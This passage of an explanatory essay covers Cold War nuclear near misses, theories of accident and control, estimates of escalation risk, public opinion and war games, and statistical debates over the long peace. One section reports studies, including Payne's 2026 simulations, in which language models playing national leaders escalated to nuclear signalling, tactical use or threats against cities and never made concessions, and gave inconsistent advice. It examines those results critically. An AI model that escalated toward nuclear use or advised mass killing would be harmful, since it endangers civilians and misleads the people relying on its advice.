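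Almost everything known about that night comes from interviews with Petrov and with his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, who made the incident public in the 1990s. Moscow has not published the centre's logs. Petrov said he had doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles and had not trusted the new system, but had been far from sure that the alarm was false.

Petrov could not launch anything himself. His warning would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, while ground radars had several minutes to detect any missiles. People disagree about whether his superiors would have waited for the radars. They might have, because Soviet planners knew the satellites were new and expected a real attack to be enormous. But less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, after commanders mistook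 it for a spy plane. Petrov stopped a dangerous mistake early, but the claim that he saved the world is true only if nobody above him would have caught it.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise attack, and relations with the West were at their worst in twenty years.

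Soviet air forces stopped most of their flights. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, later wrote that this could have innocent explanations. But on 9 November 1983, photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert at an East German base, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response. In a 1990 review, the president's board of intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The government kept the review secret until 2015.

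Putting aircraft on alert is evidence of caution, but it doesn't show what Soviet leaders believed. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said Moscow had warned its agents that NATO might be preparing for war. The historian Simon Miles argues that the war scare is largely a myth and that Soviet leaders never expected an attack that week. CIA analysts had reached a similar view in 1984, and the 1990 review criticised them for it.

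If Miles is right, Able Archer was the least dangerous of these incidents, because the Politburo would have had to choose a first strike even though NATO was not mobilising its troops. If he is wrong, Perroots's advice not to raise the American alert level mattered a great deal, because a higher alert would have seemed to Soviet leaders to confirm their fears. Perroots gave that advice without knowing how nervous the Soviets might be.

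### The Goldsboro bombs, January 1961

A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961 with two hydrogen bombs on board, each roughly 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One fell freely and hit a field. The other came down by parachute and went through most of the steps of an intentional drop. A switch that only the crew was meant to operate was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

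Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, reviewed the accident in a secret 1969 memo, made public in 2013. He concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe and that a short circuit as the plane broke up could plausibly have closed it. The bomb-disposal officer Jack ReVelle recalled that the corresponding switch on the other bomb was found in the "arm" position. Weapons engineers concluded that the impact had moved that switch and that the bomb could not have exploded because other parts had never activated.

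Defenders of the safety system point out that a safety switch prevented the explosion, as it was meant to. Jones worried that nothing else would have prevented it. An explosion would have been a terrible accident but would not necessarily have started a war. For that to happen, American officials would have had to mistake it for a Soviet attack, with no other bombs falling and no bombers or missiles on their radars.

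### Luck or control?

A long-running argument about complicated technology lies behind these disputes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, were more hopeful. They found that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if their leaders put safety first, duplicate the important parts, train constantly and let people on the spot make decisions. Their view became known as high reliability theory.

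Much of the disagreement is about whether backup safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. But if a single cause, such as an exhausted crew, can disable all three at once, the figure could be close to one in ten.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of hidden near misses, though he had expected high reliability theory to do well because these forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD did not learn that the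 report was false until the expected explosion failed to occur.

The two American alarms of June 1980 fit both theories. To check its lines to other command posts, NORAD constantly sent them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so a safety measure produced a false alarm, as Perrow might have predicted. Bomber crews started their engines. But officers rejected the warning within minutes, because the sensors had detected no missiles and the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. Three days later, engineers trying to reproduce the fault set off a second alert. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the two alarms had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war.

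The 2014 Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* described 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. It credited individual judgement, often exercised against procedure, with preventing their use. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since argued that luck is part of the explanation when the outcome did not depend on anyone's control or came about despite failures of control. He thinks governments overrate their control partly because secrecy hides these failures. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, replied in 2017 with a review of 37 alleged close calls. He thinks that most were never very close to nuclear use, and that prudent leaders and working safeguards are enough to explain why none ended in it.

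Tertrais and Pelopidas disagree partly about what to call luck. The requirement that several officers agree was a safeguard, which makes B-59 look like a success for control. But it was luck that one of those officers was calm, senior and on that submarine. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 mostly support Tertrais, since several independent barriers held. B-59 and Goldsboro support Pelopidas, because so much depended on one man in the first case and one switch in the second.

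### What 13 near misses imply

A near miss is a reason to worry more, because it reveals a way for disaster to happen that people may have ruled out. But it also ended safely, and a long run of incidents that ended safely is a reason to think that most do.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to handle the second part. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of escalation from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* incidents with no escalation, the estimated chance that the next one escalates is:

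1 / (*n* + 2)

For 13 incidents this is 1 in 15, or about 6.7 percent. Thirteen incidents in the 81 years since 1945 is 0.16 a year, so the chance of escalation is about 0.16 × 6.7 percent, or 1.1 percent a year. "Escalates" here means that someone uses a nuclear weapon, whether or not that leads to a global catastrophe. The estimate is also very imprecise. On the same assumptions, the central 90 percent range is about 0.06 to 3 percent a year.

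Other assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Chance per incident | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 incidents, independent and alike | 1 in 15 | 1.1% |
| Only the 4 most serious count | 1 in 6 | 0.8% |
| All 37 episodes on Tertrais's list count | 1 in 39 | 1.2% |
| 4 of the 13 belong to one crisis and count as one trial | 1 in 12 | 1.0% |
| 13 incidents, each unlike all the others | 1 in 3 | 5.3% |
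| 13 incidents, starting from an expected chance of 1 in 100 | 1 in 113 | 0.14% |

Changing the list of incidents barely changes the estimated yearly risk. A longer list suggests that incidents were more frequent but that each one was less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. The estimate stays near 1 in 81, roughly what counting peaceful years alone would give.

The assumption that incidents are alike matters much more. If each is unique, a safe ending to one is no evidence about the others, and the yearly risk comes out five times as high. That estimate is hard to believe, because it implies a 1 in 3 chance of escalation each time, and at those odds all 13 incidents would end safely only about once in 200 tries. The choice of prior matters too. A uniform prior implies expecting half of all incidents to end in nuclear use before seeing any evidence. That seems far too high for computer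 faults, and starting from 1 in 100 instead gives a yearly risk about one-eighth as high.

Treating incidents as independent also leaves out the worst case, in which two happen together. Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have escalated further if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation. How people responded to a false alarm in a quiet week is little evidence of how they would have responded to one on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

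Archives, unlike more arithmetic, could settle some of these questions by showing which barriers were in place and whether one cause could have removed several. To use invented numbers for B-59, suppose there was a 1 in 2 chance that Savitsky would order the torpedo made ready, a 1 in 3 chance that the other officers would let him, a 1 in 2 chance that the crew would then fire it, and a 1 in 2 chance that the Americans would reply with nuclear weapons. The chance of a nuclear exchange would then be 1 in 24. If the captains who doubted Orlov were right and the first chance was really 1 in 10, the result would fall to 1 in 120, a fivefold change from one disputed fact.

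New files can also make a known incident look worse. Hart and Goldwater gave one sentence to an alarm of 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) show that the Pentagon woke Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom, who wondered how to spend the four or five minutes he thought he had left. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from interviews and newly opened records that the Soviet captains may have considered using nuclear torpedoes more than once. Russia has still not released its files on the submarines' mission. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, notes that historians are still learning about the Cold War from newly declassified records. Much less has come out of China, Israel, Pakistan or North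 Korea, so any list of near misses partly reflects which governments open their archives.

### Did institutions learn?

NORAD fixed the particular faults it found. Before the false alarm of November 1979, it had asked for a separate computer for testing and been refused for lack of money. Afterwards it got a test centre away from the live system. After the failures of June 1980, it changed the format of its line checks and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to other command posts, which they previously could not see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their bombers. The GAO, Congress's audit office, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable.

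People also learned something between the two episodes, since no fighters took off in June. But the repairs after November did not address the faulty chip, and Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault, which he trusted people to catch. The GAO (1985) told Congress that false events were still occurring.

The United States responded more slowly to the Goldsboro accident. It improved the safety devices in its bombs and fitted more weapons with coded locks, but it kept bombers in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. It ended those flights only in 1968, after two more crashes, in Spain and Greenland, had scattered plutonium.

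Organisations could not learn from incidents that their members hid. Because the commanders kept quiet about B-59, officials in Moscow did not ask whether an exhausted captain should have a nuclear torpedo. The US Navy learned of the torpedoes only decades later, so it had no reason to reconsider how it signalled to submarines. A 1972 agreement between the two navies restricted dangerous manoeuvres at sea, but it was prompted by collisions and harassment in the 1960s rather than by B-59.

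After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet authorities corrected the satellite software and reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log. In the same years they were building Perimeter, a partly automatic system through which a few officers in a bunker could launch the country's missiles if nuclear explosions had begun and contact with the leadership was lost. Perimeter left less room for the kind of human judgement Petrov had used. But it also gave Soviet leaders less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning, because the country could now retaliate even if they died before ordering it.

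## Surveys, experiments and simulated crises

Crisis records describe the few people who controlled the weapons. Nearly everyone else could only live with the danger, and experts expected them to cope badly.

### Breakdown under bombing

In October 1938 a group of leading London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that bombing would cause three psychiatric casualties for every physical one. Titmuss calculated from the Air Staff's casualty forecasts that this ratio meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other nervous illness within six months. Both the ratio and the Air Staff's forecasts were badly wrong. In the first three months of the Blitz, London hospitals admitted about two people a week with what doctors called bomb neurosis.

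Clinics could miss people, though. Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, also consider disorders in which distress may have shown up as physical illness, such as stomach pain without an ulcer. They point out that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. A soldier with the same symptoms could hope to leave the front. Even so, they conclude that people proved tougher than planners had predicted, largely because they were adaptable and the war gave many of them something useful to do. *Public Panic and Morale*, a 2006 paper by the same group, draws on restricted government investigations and finds that panic was rare.

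Morale is harder to measure than hospital admissions. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, wartime investigators usually equated morale with cheerfulness, though a gloomy worker could still work well. Morale also varied between cities. Leeds Beckett University cites the urban historians Brad Beaven and John Griffiths, who found that sprawling cities such as London coped better than those where the bombs fell on a single centre.

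People may cope less well with a danger they can't see. The Psychologist reports that Jones gave the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground as a counter-example, with 450 people seeking care for each one who needed it. That ratio seems to come from dividing the roughly 5,500 people who went to hospital by the dozen who died, but hundreds of the others had also inhaled the gas.

The psychiatrists' forecast was more clearly a false alarm than the forecast of deaths. But endurance did not necessarily make people safer. German workers kept working under much heavier bombing than British workers faced, which helped to prolong the war.

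### Living with the bomb

Polls in the late 1940s found that most Americans expected another world war within 25 years. In the early 1980s, between a third and a half thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years. Yet few named nuclear war when pollsters asked an open question about the country's most important problem, and few prepared for it. By one estimate, Americans had built about 200,000 home fallout shelters by 1965, in a country of more than 55 million households. The psychologist Susan Fiske, who reviewed the surveys in 1987, concluded that the typical American seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Many people who told pollsters they expected war seem to have believed it without much conviction.

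Some researchers were more worried about children. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack reported in 1982 on questionnaires they had given to more than 1,000 American schoolchildren. Many wrote that the nuclear threat affected how they thought about their future, including whether to marry or have children. But the sample was not random, and asking children how the bomb has affected their plans invites gloomy answers. Better evidence comes from an annual survey of a national sample of high-school seniors, which also covered many other subjects. In the mid-1970s about 7 percent of them said they often worried about the chance of nuclear war, and by 1982 the figure was 31 percent. The fear was real and followed the news, though most seniors still did not worry often.

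The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought the calm was a symptom. He had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962 and found that many had stopped feeling anything so that they could function among the dead. He called this psychic numbing, and later applied the term to whole societies whose members knew they might die in a nuclear war and shut the knowledge out. His idea fits the polls, but so does the more ordinary explanation that people pay little attention to things they can't change. Lifton's theory is hard to test, because both worry and its absence can count as evidence for it.

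C. S. Lewis recommended something close to what Lifton diagnosed. In *On Living in an Atomic Age* (1948), the Christian writer told people to live as their ancestors had lived with plague and Viking raids. Everyone was going to die anyway, and if the bomb came, it should find them "doing sensible and human things", such as bathing the children or playing darts. This is good advice for a frightened person. But the plague came to London whatever Londoners felt about it, whereas governments decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and citizens can put pressure on governments. If everyone takes Lewis's advice and does nothing more, composure turns into neglect. (Lewis was writing about how to face death, and he did not tell anyone to do nothing more.)

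### Whether fear changed policy

In the trilogy *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters who put pressure on governments much of the credit for arms control and the absence of nuclear war.

Wittner's best case is the campaign against nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died. Japanese campaigners collected more than 30 million signatures against the bomb. In St. Louis, parents sent their children's baby teeth to scientists, who tested them for radioactive strontium. His documents show Eisenhower and his advisers worrying about world opinion in the years before the United States suspended testing in 1958. Norman Cousins, who had helped found a leading American anti-nuclear group, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev before the 1963 treaty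 and then campaigned for the Senate to approve it.

Governments gave these campaigners the thing that cost least. Once the treaty had moved the tests underground, the protests faded.

The Freeze movement of the early 1980s wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people joined a rally in New York in June 1982. That November, voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a ballot on it. But no freeze followed, and new American missiles arrived in Western Europe on schedule in late 1983 despite enormous protests there. A year later, President Reagan won re-election, carrying 49 states.

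Wittner replies that the protests changed Reagan's policy even though they did not defeat him. In 1981, partly to answer European protesters, Reagan had proposed that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and this proposal became the basis of the INF Treaty. The historian Paul Lettow, however, argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before the Freeze. Admirers of Reagan's military build-up say it forced the Soviet Union to bargain. Gorbachev's arrival explains the timing of the treaty better than either protest or the build-up. The effect of protest is hard to isolate because people protest most when relations are at their worst, and very bad relations tend to improve anyway. Protest probably influenced what governments proposed and when, but there is little sign that it made a government give up a weapon it still wanted.

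### The nuclear taboo

Protest may also have had a slower effect. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that campaigners helped create a norm that makes using nuclear weapons unthinkable rather than merely disadvantageous. She studied American decisions during the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War because deterrence alone does not easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none.

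In November 1950, with Chinese troops driving the Americans back in Korea, Truman told reporters that the atomic bomb was under active consideration and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. Pauly (2010) notes in *Containing the Atom* that this was untrue, but it alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, so much that he flew to Washington to plead with Truman. In February 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained to colleagues that the Soviet Union had set atomic weapons apart from all others. He wanted to break down this "false distinction".

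Dulles's complaint is good evidence that a norm existed, but also that he did not share it and saw it as a political obstacle. The United States had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In 1950 it wanted to keep its few hundred bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, and there were few good targets in Korea. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call the norm a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep up because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent.

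The non-use of nuclear weapons in the Gulf War is also consistent with a calculation about their military usefulness. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011) says there is no sign that anyone seriously discussed using tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, against Iraq. But Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered a study of their use. It found that seriously damaging one armoured division would take a considerable number of these weapons, and he had the study destroyed.

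### What Americans tell researchers

Leaders usually had a combination of moral, political and military reasons to hold back. An experiment can change one of these reasons and keep the others the same.

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked several hundred Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the same number of civilians would die either way. When both options had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional missiles had only a 45 percent chance, about half did. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, most of those who still preferred conventional weapons feared setting a precedent, and fewer gave moral reasons.

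In a later experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) adapted Truman's dilemma of 1945. In its scenario, the United States is winning a ground war in Iran, but finishing it would kill 20,000 Americans. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war. Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60 percent of respondents would approve if the president ordered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60 percent if it would kill 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Fewer chose the strike when asked which option they themselves preferred, about 56 percent when it would kill 100,000 and 48 percent when it would kill 2 million.

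American support for the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has fallen since 1945. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that in November 1945, 53.5 percent of Americans approved of using both bombs, while 22.7 percent thought Truman should have dropped many more without delay. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* puts support for Truman's decision at 85 percent just after the war and 45 percent in 2015. The decline looks like a growing taboo against using nuclear weapons, though the Iran experiment suggests that the taboo weakens once American soldiers are in danger again.

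In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the Iran scenario to 2,957 American adults, all paid volunteers from an online panel. The number of American soldiers expected to die ranged from 100 to 40,000, and some versions gave no number. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers at risk. The larger strikes had significant support even when only 100 soldiers were expected to die. Killing 2 million people to save 100 soldiers means killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved.

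Other answers were inconsistent. A strike that saved 8,000 soldiers won less support when it cut losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it cut them from 8,000 to zero. People who opposed a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians could also come to support it when they saw it beside one that would kill 2 million. Slovic and colleagues attribute some of this to psychic numbing, a term they use more narrowly than Lifton did, to mean a loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. If people were following a strict taboo or calculating carefully, such small changes to the question would not change their answers.

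Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. In a real crisis, people would hear from generals, allies and members of Congress. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff in Sagan's experiments offered no opinion, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a nuclear strike. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, calls this line of research theoretically problematic. A norm can work through alliances, laws and military procedures even if many citizens do not feel it. The Iran scenario also leaves out nuclear retaliation, so it is weak evidence about a war between nuclear powers.

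The public's answers are therefore a poor guide to what leaders will do. American presidents have been more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than these respondents for 81 years, including in wars that were going badly. The experiments do show that a president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon could probably find public support for it, at least at first.

### War games with human players

In war games, officials and officers play out a crisis they might one day face. Pauly studied the records of American games from the Cold War and found that senior players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario gave them a military reason to.

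Other games went badly. In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a game called Proud Prophet, in which the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly took part. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, who was also involved, limited nuclear strikes meant to stop the war led to an all-out nuclear exchange with half a billion dead.

Late in the Obama administration, officials played a scenario in which Russia fires a nuclear weapon at NATO forces during a war over the Baltic states. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports that a group of deputies chose to respond with conventional weapons. When their bosses played the same scenario, they chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had no part in the attack.

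Two groups from the same government gave opposite answers, so we can learn very little from one game. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them more reckless than they would be in a real crisis, or more cautious if colleagues are judging them.

### Language models in simulated crises

In February 2026 newspapers reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) was the source, and it had not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had three large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.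 On each turn both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Payne reports the 95 percent figure, which is 20 of 21 games, for two different counts. The first is of games in which both sides at least signalled nuclear use, such as by announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". The second is of games in which at least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first count in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) then said that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, which sounds like a share of all decisions.

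Each model's own rate of tactical use was below 95 percent. The rates below cover the 14 times each model played a leader, counting a game against a copy of itself twice.

| Level reached at least once | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
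| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In total, 32 of the 42 players (76 percent) reached the level of tactical use. Even that may be too high, because Payne counts every action from a tactical strike upwards, including two that only threaten an attack on cities. Three times in the tournament, a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Accidents also raised the numbers. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Two of the three all-out wars began this way. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that both games ended immediately, so the model had no chance to respond to the accident.

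The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario the models read that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that with the nation facing annihilation "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 also escalated more often under a deadline, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight games with one and in only one of the six without. Payne's most striking result is that no model ever made a concession, but under these rules a concession would normally have lost territory.

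Different designs produce very different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. They expected escalation, but the players made nuclear demonstrations and did not go to war. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one side has nuclear weapons, and it always wins if it launches them.

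In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) replaced the game with multiple-choice questions. They gave eight models thousands of versions of 151 scenarios, asked each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. The models picked one of these two options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

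None of these studies had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so they can't show whether the models are more or less restrained than human leaders. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but that game had no nuclear options. Simulations with models also provide almost no evidence about why human leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, because the models had nothing to lose and had learned from human writing, including decades of Cold War strategy.

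How much we can learn from the simulations about future AI systems depends on what job those systems get. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he added that armed forces already use such models for advice. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would never follow a machine's advice on nuclear war against their own judgement. If a model only gives advice, its inconsistency may matter more than its aggression. Jensen and colleagues collected five answers from each model to each crisis question, and all five agreed on only 43 percent of the questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others.

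## Statistics on whether major war has become less likely

Real wars are better evidence than simulated ones, and none since 1945 has been a world war. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace". He was astonished that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone forty years without fighting each other, despite confrontations that might have led to war in earlier times. He did not think the world was peaceful. His list of what else happened in those decades, quoted in *After the Hemoclysm* by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, includes "protracted and devastating limited wars". The psychologist Steven Pinker widened the claim in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that violence of almost every kind had declined.

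People who think major war has become less likely propose several causes. Nuclear weapons made war between the superpowers close to suicidal. Trade gave countries more to lose, and more of them became democracies, which rarely fight one another. Mueller argues that people gradually came to see war as a stupid way to settle disputes. Others think that two world wars had exhausted the countries that fought them.

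Statisticians have argued for more than a decade about whether the peace since 1945 is only a lucky run, in which case it would need no explanation.

### What the data count

Most of the studies use a list of wars kept by the Correlates of War project, which American political scientists founded in 1963. The project defines an interstate war as one between recognised states that killed at least 1,000 soldiers in battle, and it lists 95 of them between 1823 and 2003. The list leaves out civilian deaths, so it gives 16.6 million deaths for the Second World War instead of 60 million or more.

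Spagat and colleagues object to the word "recognised". Before the League of Nations, a state counted only if Britain or France recognised it. The list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, while European armies were conquering much of both. It also omits civil wars such as the Taiping Rebellion in China, which may have killed tens of millions of people. These omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which hides any decline since. Better medicine, by contrast, can make war seem to have declined more than it has. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out that many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive, so a modern war can look smaller than an equally violent old one.

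Researchers also have to decide whether to divide deaths by the world's population. A war that killed a million soldiers would have killed about 61 of every 100,000 people alive in 1900, but about 14 in 2010. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) objects that dividing by population assumes that doubling the number of Canadians would make a war in Yemen bloodier. Spagat and colleagues reply that we divide murders by population for good reason. Both are right, but about different questions, because the rate measures a random person's risk of dying in battle and can fall just because the population grew, even if governments are as ready to fight as ever.

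### Why a long quiet spell says so little

Suppose a new war begins every two years. Ninety-nine wars in a hundred kill 20,000 soldiers each, and one in a hundred kills 10 million. The average war then kills about 120,000, and the rare large wars cause more than 80 percent of all deaths. Any 64 years would contain 32 wars, and the chance that none of them is a large one is 0.99^32, or 72 percent. In most such periods, someone counting the dead would find an average of 20,000 per war, a sixth of the true figure, and might conclude that major war had become less likely, even though the odds were the same.

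Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the 1940s that the sizes of real wars follow a smooth version of it, called a power law. In Clauset's estimate, which covers wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the share of wars that kill more than *x* soldiers is:

(7,061 / *x*)^0.53

By this formula, wars ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights also followed a power law, with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

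Pinker discussed heavy tails in his book and accepted that a war killing 100 million people was "not astronomically unlikely". His critics argue that he should have given more weight to what heavy tails imply about the trend he described.

### Tests that find no change

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, civilians included. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, a sixty-year period will pass without one about half the time, so the recent absence of such conflicts is not unusual. They also estimate that the average death toll of past wars understates the true average by at least a third, because a war much bigger than any so far is possible. Their figures for ancient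 and medieval wars are often little better than guesses, although they show that dropping or altering many of them barely changes the result. Spagat and colleagues set the study aside because the data are not public.

Clauset's test uses only the better-documented wars since 1823. To model a world in which nothing has changed, he keeps each war's real start date but draws its size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. He counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, about one every six years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen. In his simulations, a period at least as long and as quiet as the second appeared 62 percent of the time.

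The 62 percent figure is the chance of such a spell beginning anywhere in the record, and the chance of one beginning in 1945 is much lower. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports that the Correlates of War list has 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6 percent of the time. Clauset's broader question makes sense if people picked 1945 because they had noticed the quiet that followed, but the invention of nuclear weapons is a fair reason to think 1945 was special anyway, which would justify the narrower question. The long peace therefore looks somewhat more surprising than the 62 percent figure implies, though chance could still explain it.

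Clauset (2018) calculated in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* that the postwar pattern of relative peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant. He told Nautilus that this might take less time with a model that included more information, such as who was fighting and why.

According to Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also recommended patience in 2013, suggesting a wait of 150 years from the last major war before judging whether war had declined. In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), he fitted one power law to the wars up to 1945 and another to those since. The second curve should have fallen more steeply if wars had become less likely to grow huge, but he could not show that it did.

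### Tests that find a change

Three Norwegian researchers analyzed the same 95 wars and reached a different conclusion. They looked for a change-point, a date at which letting a model's parameters change makes it fit the data better.

In an early version, published by the University of Oslo in 2018, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort studied the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths. The best candidate for a change was February 1965, when the Vietnam War was escalating. His estimates imply very different chances that a war which passes the threshold will go on to become enormous:

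| Battle deaths | No change since 1823 | Before February 1965 | After February 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| More than 1 million | 7% | 11% | 1% |
| More than 10 million | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |

If the last column is right, the danger of a war on the scale of the Second World War has fallen about thirtyfold. But that column is based on 14 wars, none of which came near 10 million battle deaths, so its bottom figure is an extrapolation.

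Hjort calculated that chance alone would produce a contrast this strong only 7 times in 1,000. That overstates the evidence, because he had searched for the date with the greatest contrast. His more general test for a change at any date was not significant, and a version designed to detect a single break fell just short of significance.

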